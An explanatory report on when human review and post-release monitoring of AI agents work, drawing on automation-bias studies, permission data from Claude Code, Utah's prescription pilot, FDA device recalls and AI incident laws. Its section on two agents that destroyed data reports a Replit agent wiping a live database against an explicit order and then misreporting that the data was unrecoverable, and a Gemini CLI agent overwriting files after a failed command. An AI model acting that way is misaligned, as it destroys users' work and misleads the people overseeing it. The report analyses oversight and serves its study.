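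Vaccaro and colleagues found that people working with AI generally did better than people alone. But for an agent that is already more accurate than the clerks, the results suggest that giving clerks the final decision on every payment could increase mistakes. The experiments covered many tasks and ways of working together, though, and few resembled a trained accountant who checks payments and can phone a supplier.

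Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, tested how readily specialists follow a wrong suggestion. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale, each shown with a rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggested ratings were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the other 40 were wrong.

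| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was correct | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the cases wrong when the suggestion was wrong. That group had only five radiologists, and nobody's health depended on their answers. Still, real systems could be harder to check in one respect, because their errors are usually much rarer than 12 in 40. In the laboratory study *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner found that people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. The invoice agent's errors would be even rarer, at 0.3%.

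The Swedish MASAI trial shows that people and AI can also work together well. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary breast screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read most of the mammograms, and two read those with the highest scores. Hernström and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025 that screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in ordinary screening, with almost the same rate of false alarms and 44% fewer readings. Results published in *The Lancet* in 2026 showed that cancers that appeared between screenings, some of which are tumours that screening missed, were no more common in the AI group (1.55 per 1,000 women, compared with 1.76).

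MASAI supports focusing people's attention on the highest-risk cases, as the company would by reviewing only 200 payments. But the trial measured the effect of adding AI to radiologists' work and had no group in which the software decided alone, so it can't show how much the radiologists' review added.

### When the reviewer is less accurate than the system

Suppose an AI system diagnoses 80% of a set of hard cases correctly, physicians working alone diagnose 40% correctly, and one of them has to approve the system's diagnosis in 100 cases. The system would be wrong in 20. If the physician's mistakes were independent of the system's, the physician would be right in about eight of those 20 cases and wrong in about 48 of the 80 that the system got right. Overriding the system would improve the results only if physicians were more than six times as likely to do it when they were right as when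 they were wrong. Even physicians who were right 60% of the time would have to be nearly three times as likely. The true requirement is probably higher, because cases the system gets wrong are likely to be difficult for people too.

However, checking an answer is often easier than finding one. A physician who could not have diagnosed a rare disease might still see that the proposed drug would be dangerous for a patient with kidney failure. A reviewer who disagrees with the agent could also order another test instead of overriding its decision. A reviewer who is less accurate than the agent can therefore help if the job is to look for particular dangers and ask for more evidence. Requiring such a reviewer to decide every case again would usually make the results worse.

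### How people approve an agent's actions

Coding agents provide the most data on how people review agents in everyday use. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked its user for permission before actions such as running a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of these requests. Most of the commands were probably safe, so the approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness. But many users also found ways to avoid the requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

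Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment, and partway through each session the researchers replaced one permission request with one for an obviously dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

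At a catch rate of 13.6%, the clerk would prevent only four of the invoice agent's 30 daily errors, and an error would have to cost about 49 times as much as a wrongful stop for review to be worthwhile. An accountant handling an employer's money would probably be more careful than a tester with nothing at stake. But low stakes can't easily explain why the testers did so much worse after 50 requests, because the stakes were just as low at the start of a session.

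Anthropic also gave the same commands to an automatic check, which blocked 937 of them (89%). The testers caught only six of the 116 it missed, or about 5%. If their mistakes had been independent of the check's, they would have caught about 16. Adding a human reviewer would have raised the overall catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%. In this experiment, people provided little of the independent error detection expected from review.

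The company published these results to explain why it was replacing most permission requests with the automatic check, so it had an interest in how they came out. The check missed 7% of the attacks even after the research group Apollo Research had attacked it and Anthropic had strengthened it. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Users were much less passive when Claude Code showed them a plan for a whole task, and rejected 39% of plans. Some of those rejections must have been matters of taste, but people still seem to pay more attention to one important decision than to the 60th small one.

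Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. That can work for code, which usually takes a while to write and can often be changed back. It would work badly for the invoice agent, because a payment takes seconds and would finish before the clerk could interrupt it.

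### What happens when the volume doubles

Even careful reviewers may not keep up with an agent. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had told them to double their output with AI. They used records of 196,212 pull requests (proposed code changes) from January 2024 to April 2026. Output per developer did double. The total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer had about twice as much to do.

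| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer commented on about as many pull requests as before but approved twice as many without comment. A rule that a person must approve every change would not have revealed this shift, since an approval without comment satisfies it.

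The decline in human review caused no visible damage. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes than before, and they did not have to fix AI-written code unusually often. Human review may have been catching few serious faults, or the AI reviewers may have replaced it adequately. But He and colleagues warn that these measures miss many defects, outages and maintenance problems. The study also covers only one company, which had unusually generous access to AI tools, and it can't show what would have happened if people had kept reviewing as thoroughly.

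### When reviewers lose practice

A reviewer who no longer does the work may become worse at judging it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths during colonoscopies. The clinics still performed some colonoscopies without AI, so the researchers could compare doctors' unaided work in the three months before and after its introduction. Doctors working unaided found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients before the introduction and 22.4% of 648 patients after it.

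All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so the fall was not due to inexperience. But the study was not randomized, and differences between the patients or a busier schedule could explain part of the fall. The size of the effect is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

Clerks could lose skill in the same way if they approved payments all day and never prepared one. They would then be less able to take over when the agent failed. The company sends clerks a random 2% of invoices, about 200 a day, as a control group to measure the agent. This would also keep the clerks in practice.

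### Accountability, local knowledge and the brake

The other three reasons for review don't all depend on catching many errors.

Accountability requires a person or company that can answer for a decision, and requiring a clerk to sign off on each payment is a poor way to provide accountability. A clerk who approved 10,000 payments in an eight-hour day would have less than three seconds for each. If one went to a fraudster, the company could blame the clerk for a mistake that nobody in that job could have prevented. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact in a crash. Holding the company responsible for every payment its agent makes would put the blame on the party that can lower the agent's limits or switch it off.

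Local knowledge is a better argument for review. A clerk who knows about the dispute with the builder will stop an invoice that looks correct. This fits the finding by Vaccaro and colleagues that combinations of people and AI do well when the person is better at the task. But the clerk's knowledge helps with only the few payments it concerns, and the company could put some of it in the agent's records by marking the builder's account as disputed.

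Mandatory review is most valuable when it applies to few actions. In a sample of about a million actions by agents using its models, Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A language model classified each action separately, so the estimate may have missed harm that built up over several steps. If the estimate is roughly right, people could review every irreversible action and still leave more than 99% of actions unreviewed. A delay, such as the 24-hour hold on payments to new accounts, can also serve as a safeguard without a reviewer, because it gives the real supplier time to object.

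### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah is testing whether a period of human review can justify letting an AI system act alone. In January 2026 the company Doctronic began using AI to renew prescriptions there, under an agreement that suspends some of the state's licensing rules for 12 months. The system checks the patient's identity, a photograph of the label and a prescription database, then asks about side effects, other drugs and changes in health. It can renew about 190 common drugs for up to 90 days, but it can't start a treatment, change a dose or handle controlled substances.

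The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out three phases of review:

1. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, physicians review every decision afterwards.
3. From then on, physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month, which resembles the sampled review the FDA has suggested for devices already on sale.

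On 20 April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot. The state refused the next day. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the pilot was already safe because physicians were reviewing every renewal, and the system would have to show consistent safety before moving to the next phase.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When a reviewer asked for more information instead, a second physician looked at the case. At least one physician supported 97% of the recommended renewals. Out of 100 requests, the first reviewer did not agree with about six recommended renewals, and about two of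 those had no support from either reviewer. The AI referred the other 28 requests to a physician, and physicians considered about nine of those referrals too cautious.

These figures measure agreement more than safety. The physicians worked for Doctronic and judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered, so they could easily miss a problem that the AI had failed to ask about. A second physician reviewed only the cases where the first disagreed with the AI, which could only raise the agreement rate. A second review of the approved renewals might have raised doubts about some of them. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the licensing board, makes a fairer comparison. It reports that reviewers agreed with the AI about as often as with each other, though this doesn't show whether they were right.

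The American College of Physicians, a professional body for internal medicine specialists, opposes letting AI approve renewals without a physician reviewing them at the time. It argues that a refill request can be a chance to discover that a patient is getting worse. A physician who sees only the AI's notes is less likely to discover this than one who knows the patient. In its May *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered whether to require access to patients' existing health records, and the slides list improved requirements for records among the changes to the pilot.

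The number of patients is also small for deciding whether physicians can stop checking renewals in advance. Even if none of the first 250 came to harm, the harm rate could be as high as 1.2% by the rule of three, or 12 patients in every 1,000. Doctronic's proposal lists the rates it will report, such as agreement between physicians and the AI, but not the levels they must reach before those checks stop. The company also told Fierce Healthcare that it could "tune the system" to approve more requests. If it does, the physicians' reviews will be evidence about an earlier version.

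About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefits yet. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in July that Doctronic expected to move to fully automated refills soon. But about seven months in, the pilot was still in its first phase, and the state had begun an independent review of the data. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) lists three more companies with pilots in the programme by October: Legion, Nolla and August AI.

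Utah has been right to widen the AI's autonomy slowly and to bring in outside reviewers. Its first phase would provide much stronger evidence if some physicians questioned a random sample of patients themselves, without seeing the AI's notes, and the state compared their decisions with the AI's.

### Conditions for useful review

The evidence supports requiring human review when five conditions hold. For the invoice agent, they would mean the following:

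- The clerk reviews few cases, such as the 200 risky payments a day.
- The clerk has independent information, and phones the supplier on the number already on file, not the one on the invoice. It also helps to look at the purchase order before seeing what the agent recommends.
- The clerk has enough time, perhaps ten minutes for each payment, and the company hires more clerks or slows the agent down if the queue grows.
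- The clerk has the authority to refuse, so the payment stays on hold until someone resolves the doubt, and a manager doesn't penalise the clerk for a reasonable stop that proves unnecessary.
- The company measures how many errors the clerks catch.

The company can measure the catch rate by planting errors. Airport security services do this by inserting pictures of weapons into the X-ray images of real bags. The company could add five false invoices a day to the clerks' queue and have the payment system block any that a clerk approved. After about 19 working days it would have 95 results, enough to estimate a catch rate near 60% to within about ten percentage points. It should count different kinds of error separately, because a clerk who notices every mistyped amount may still miss most forgeries. Planted errors should also help keep clerks alert, since people are better at finding things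 that turn up more often.

The company can then estimate how much the review reduces its losses. If clerks catch 60% of planted forgeries, and those are as hard to spot as real ones, the company can expect to lose roughly 40% as much to forgeries as it would without review. If they catch 10%, the agent is almost as dangerous as one that pays without approval, and it should meet the same standard of evidence before deployment.

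## Whether monitoring and recalls catch failures in time

Mistakes that get past both the tests and the clerks may still do little harm if somebody notices them quickly. Supporters of early release count on quick detection, and device regulators have decades of experience with it.

### How device failures come to light

Most reports of device failures come from manufacturers. Under the FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements*, a manufacturer has 30 days to report that its device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that would probably cause one if it happened again. The limit is five working days if the public needs urgent protection. Hospitals must report deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer within ten working days, but they normally report serious injuries only to the manufacturer. They don't have to report malfunctions that hurt nobody, although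 those can be the earliest warning.

Doctors and patients can also report problems to the FDA voluntarily. The agency publishes the reports it receives in a database called MAUDE. The FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* warns that nobody can calculate a failure rate from these reports, because many failures go unreported and the database doesn't record how often people use each device. A report also doesn't prove that the device caused the harm.

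Registries avoid part of this problem by recording implants whether or not they fail, which is how Australia's registry exposed the ASR hip. But Hoogervorst and colleagues note that only 68% of knee prostheses appear in at least two national registries in sufficient numbers, and an implant can look better than it is in a country where surgeons are slow to operate again. Hospitals also fail to report some complications. *Device infections related to cardiac resynchronization therapy in clinical practice* found 59 major complications within a year among 171 patients at one hospital. The hospital had reported nine of them to the national registry, and none of the five deaths related to infection.

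In Europe, manufacturers must issue field safety notices, which tell users about a problem and how the manufacturer is correcting it. Ren and colleagues searched MAUDE and the notices published by regulators in 18 countries for the 903 AI devices in their study. Of the 43 recalled devices, seven appeared only in the European notices, six only in MAUDE, eight in both and 22 in neither. The manufacturers may have found those 22 faults themselves, and some notices may have accompanied a recall instead of preceding it. Still, anyone watching only one source would have missed many of the problems.

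### Missing and late reports

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO's *Medical Devices* (1989) described a study of ten hospitals in which the FDA knew of less than 1% of the device problems that had occurred. GAO's *Medical Devices* (1987) found that hospital staff told manufacturers about only 51% of problems with defective equipment. If both figures were typical, most of the information got lost after it reached the manufacturer.

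Those studies predate the 1990 law that required hospitals to report, but underreporting continues. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* pooled surveys of health professionals and estimated that 45% had encountered harm or a problem involving a device, while 17% had ever reported one. The surveys differed greatly, so these averages are rough. The reports that are filed may also be of little use. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* examined 943 American reports on AI devices and found that they had extensive gaps in information.

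Reporting can improve a great deal. The FDA set up MedSun, a network of more than 350 hospitals and other facilities, to overcome underreporting. According to GAO, the agency had been receiving 0.045 reports per hospital, while the network's members averaged about 7.5 a year. Hospitals that join such a network are probably more willing to report than most, but that can hardly explain the whole increase.

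Late reports are a separate problem. BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* summarises a study, published in *The BMJ* in March 2025, of 4.4 million manufacturer reports that the FDA received between September 2019 and December 2022:

| When the report arrived | Share of reports |
|---|---|
| Within 30 days, as the law requires | 71% |
| After 31 to 180 days | 4.5% |
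| After more than 180 days | 9.1% |
| Unknown, because the dates were missing or invalid | 15.5% |

The figure of more than 1.2 million reports that missed the deadline includes the undated ones. About 600,000 were demonstrably late, including 1,004 reports of deaths. Three manufacturers and 13 devices accounted for more than half of the late reports. Reports were late more often for high-risk devices (22.4% in Class III, compared with 6.9% in Class I), where a delay can do the most damage. The study couldn't establish why the reports were late or whether the delays harmed anyone.

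### What auditors found about recalls

GAO's *Medical Device Recalls* (2025) examined the 3,934 recalls that began in fiscal years 2020 to 2024. Manufacturers identified the problem in 96% of them. The FDA identified it in 145 cases, formally requested one further recall and ordered none. It has used its power to order a recall only four times, most recently in 1992.

These figures could mean that manufacturers are diligent, or that the FDA seldom learns of a problem before the manufacturers act. One case suggests the second explanation is sometimes right. In 2023 an FDA inspector found that a company's warming blankets had burned patients and that the company had not reported the burns. The FDA sent a warning letter in March 2024, and the recall began that December.

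The FDA receives two to four million reports a year and doesn't have enough staff to follow up every recall. FDA officials told GAO that they often skip reviewing manufacturers' progress reports and checking in person that customers have acted, because they give priority to the most dangerous recalls and to the early stages of a recall. The FDA also cannot require manufacturers to follow its advice on how to carry out recalls they started themselves. Of the recalls the FDA had formally closed, 74% took longer than its three-month target. Late closure is mostly a paperwork problem, though it may lead patients to avoid a device that the manufacturer has already repaired. The skipped checks are more worrying, because a recall can't protect patients at a hospital that never received the letter.

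### Eleven years of complaints about Philips machines

Philips Respironics makes ventilators and CPAP machines, which blow air through a mask to keep a sleeping patient's airway open. To make the machines quieter, the company lined them with a polyurethane foam that can crumble in heat and humidity. ProPublica, working with the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette, reconstructed what happened before the recall, and the FDA (2024) gives the later dates:

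- **June 2010:** Philips found foam particles in a machine that a customer had returned.
- **End of 2014:** The company had received more than 500 complaints.
- **2015:** It learned that foam was breaking down in ventilators in Japan. Those machines got repairs, but Philips kept using the foam elsewhere.
- **April 2018:** An engineer wrote to the foam supplier that the material was getting into the air path, which was "not a good situation for our users".
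- **2019:** Philips opened a formal investigation.
- **April 2021:** It told the FDA that it planned to act.
- **June 2021:** It announced a recall that eventually covered 15 million devices, and in July the FDA put the recall in Class I.
- **March 2022:** The FDA ordered Philips to notify users properly, because its efforts had been inadequate.
- **April 2024:** A federal court imposed a plan for replacing or repairing the machines, or in some cases refunding part of the price.

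According to the FDA's *Problems Reported with Recalled Philips Ventilators, BiPAP Machines, and CPAP Machines* (2024), Philips submitted 30 reports about the foam between 2011 and April 2021, none of which mentioned an injury or death. The two news organisations counted more than 3,700 complaints that Philips withheld until the FDA got involved. On those figures, fewer than one complaint in 100 had reached the agency by April 2021. Philips said it had assessed complaints case by case and understood the problem's possible significance only in early 2021. It also says later tests found the chemicals from the foam to be within safety limits, but experts consulted by the reporters dispute this.

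The FDA received few reports while the fault was spreading, but many more after the recall. By the end of September 2023 it had more than 116,000, including 561 of deaths. The FDA cautions that these reports can't show what caused an illness. Publicity must have prompted many of them, so the number of reports partly reflects how much attention a product is getting.

### Five hundred wrong payments

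Suppose suppliers report one in 100 of the invoice agent's wrong payments to its developer, and the developer acts after five reports. On average, the agent will have made 5/0.01 = 500 wrong payments by then. The actual number would vary by chance, but it would be between about 200 and 900 in nine cases out of ten.

The agent's failure rate doesn't change how many wrong payments it makes before the fifth report. At ten wrong payments a day, the fifth report comes after about 50 days, and at one a day, it comes after about 500 days. In both cases, the agent has made about 500 wrong payments by then. A lower failure rate gives the company more correct payments in the meantime, but only better reporting or an earlier trigger reduces the number of mistakes before anyone acts.

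| Share of wrong payments reported | Wrong payments before the fifth report | Days, at ten wrong payments a day | Days, at one a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 500 | 50 | 500 |
| 10% | 50 | 5 | 50 |
| 50% | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| 100% | 5 | Half a day | 5 |

Acting after two reports instead of five would cut the 500 to 200 but cause more false alarms. The developer should not restart the count with each new version, because an agent that changes weekly and makes one wrong payment a day would almost never collect five reports against a single version, and the developer might never act.

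The table assumes that reports arrive at once. If *k* reports trigger action, *r* is the share of failures reported, *f* the number of failures a day and *d* the delay in days before a report arrives, the expected number of failures is

*k*/*r* + *f* × *d*

Here a lower failure rate reduces only the second term. If suppliers take 30 days to notice a missing payment, an agent that makes ten mistakes a day will make 300 more in that time, for a total of 800. At an average loss of $2,000 per mistake, that is $1.6 million.

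### Where agents differ from devices

An agent can log every action, so its developer knows how many payments it has made. The FDA can't get an equivalent count for devices from MAUDE. A payment to a forged account looks like any other payment in the log, so the developer can't tell from the log that it was wrong. But once someone has identified the fault, the developer can search the log for every similar case, whereas Philips had to ask patients to register their machines.

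Withdrawal is also faster. A developer that runs the agent on its own servers can switch it off in minutes, and even the GPT-4o update was withdrawn within days. Restoring an earlier version is usually safer than rushing out a repair. For example, Philips repaired its ventilators with a different foam, which in some of them was at risk of coming loose and blocking the air inlet, according to the FDA.

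An update can also spread a fault to every customer at once. Suppose 1,000 companies use the invoice agent and a faulty update causes ten wrong payments a day at each. If every report went to one place immediately, the fifth report would arrive after 72 minutes and 500 wrong payments. If each company counted only its own reports, there would be 500,000 wrong payments by the time each had received five. If suppliers took 30 days to notice, about 300,000 wrong payments would go out even with pooled reports. Pooling reports can therefore greatly reduce the number of wrong payments, but it can't make up for slow detection.

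Some agents can't be withdrawn. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone can download and run a copy. The developer can announce a fault and release a better version, but it may not know who has copies of the old one and can't switch them off. A company that builds an agent on such a model can still stop its own service.

### Two agents that destroyed data

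In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software founders, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. Although he had told the agent not to make any more changes, it ran a command that wiped the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. Lemkin, who described the episode in public posts, was working with the agent at the time and learned what had happened by questioning it. The agent told him the data could not be restored, but he recovered it by returning to an earlier version. Replit's chief executive apologised and said the company would keep development databases separate from live ones.

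The same month, Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, asked Google's Gemini CLI, another coding agent, to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as if it had worked. Each file it then "moved" overwrote the one before. Gupta found out when he looked for the files, and he couldn't get them back. He was only experimenting, so the loss was small.

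Public coding tests of the time would not have predicted either failure. The bug-fixing benchmark SWE-bench Verified, for example, doesn't test whether an agent obeys an order to stop or checks that a folder exists before moving files into it. Both users noticed quickly because they were waiting for the result, but a company that makes 10,000 automatic payments a day isn't waiting for each one. What the users could recover depended on whether there was an earlier copy that the agent couldn't reach. Lemkin's case also shows that someone has to check the damage instead of relying on the agent's account of it.

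### What the law requires developers to report

| Rule | Who must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force | Developers of frontier models | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Large developers of frontier models | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers of those systems | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
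| EU Code of Practice, most advanced models | Model developers that have signed it | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

These deadlines are mostly shorter than the 30 days that device manufacturers normally get, but the definitions of an incident are much narrower. California's covers four kinds of event:

- Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and death or injury results.
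- A developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk causes actual harm. The law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, in certain ways.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

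New York's law builds on California's. Neither law would require a report about Lemkin's database, Gupta's files, or 500 misdirected payments. Both also apply to the model's developer, which may never hear about a failure in a product that another company built on the model.

The EU's definition is wider, since it includes serious harm to property and breaches of fundamental rights. But the duty to report incidents involving high-risk systems won't apply until at least December 2027, and it wouldn't cover an agent that pays suppliers. The model's developer might have to report one enormous loss, but probably not a long series of $500 mistakes. People outside the companies involved might not learn of those mistakes, so another customer's agent could keep making them.

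A device malfunction can require a report even if it hurt nobody. An equivalent rule for agents would cover near misses, such as when an agent tries to pay a fraudster and the bank happens to block the payment.

### When monitoring could replace evidence before release

Monitoring can replace premarket evidence only if the company can tolerate the failures that happen before monitoring works. For the invoice agent, the expected loss is (*k*/*r* + *f* × *d*) × *L*, where *L* is the average loss per failure. The company should estimate this loss before release, using a cautious figure for the share of failures that people will report.

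The company can find a larger share of the mistakes by looking for them instead of waiting for complaints. If accountants checked a random 1,000 of each day's 10,000 payments and recognised every mistake within a day, they would find five mistakes for about every 50 wrong payments, and ten more wrong payments would go out during the delay. The expected loss would fall from $1.6 million to $120,000. At two minutes a payment, the checks would take about 33 hours of work a day, so the company might reduce the sample once the agent had a good record. The company could also use the audits to measure how well ordinary reporting works. If it estimated from them that 300 payments in a month were wrong, and suppliers had reported three, then suppliers would be reporting 1% of the mistakes.

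Someone other than the developer should receive reports of failures and combine them across customers, because a developer may withhold them, as Philips did with thousands of complaints until the FDA got involved. The company using the agent should also decide in advance how many confirmed mistakes are enough to stop the agent, and give a named person the authority to stop it at any hour. That person needs to have practised switching the agent off and restoring the records from copies the agent can't alter.

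Monitoring and recalls are not enough if even the first failure is unacceptable, as with the agent that starts clot-dissolving treatment. Monitoring such an agent can add to the evidence from before release but can't replace it.
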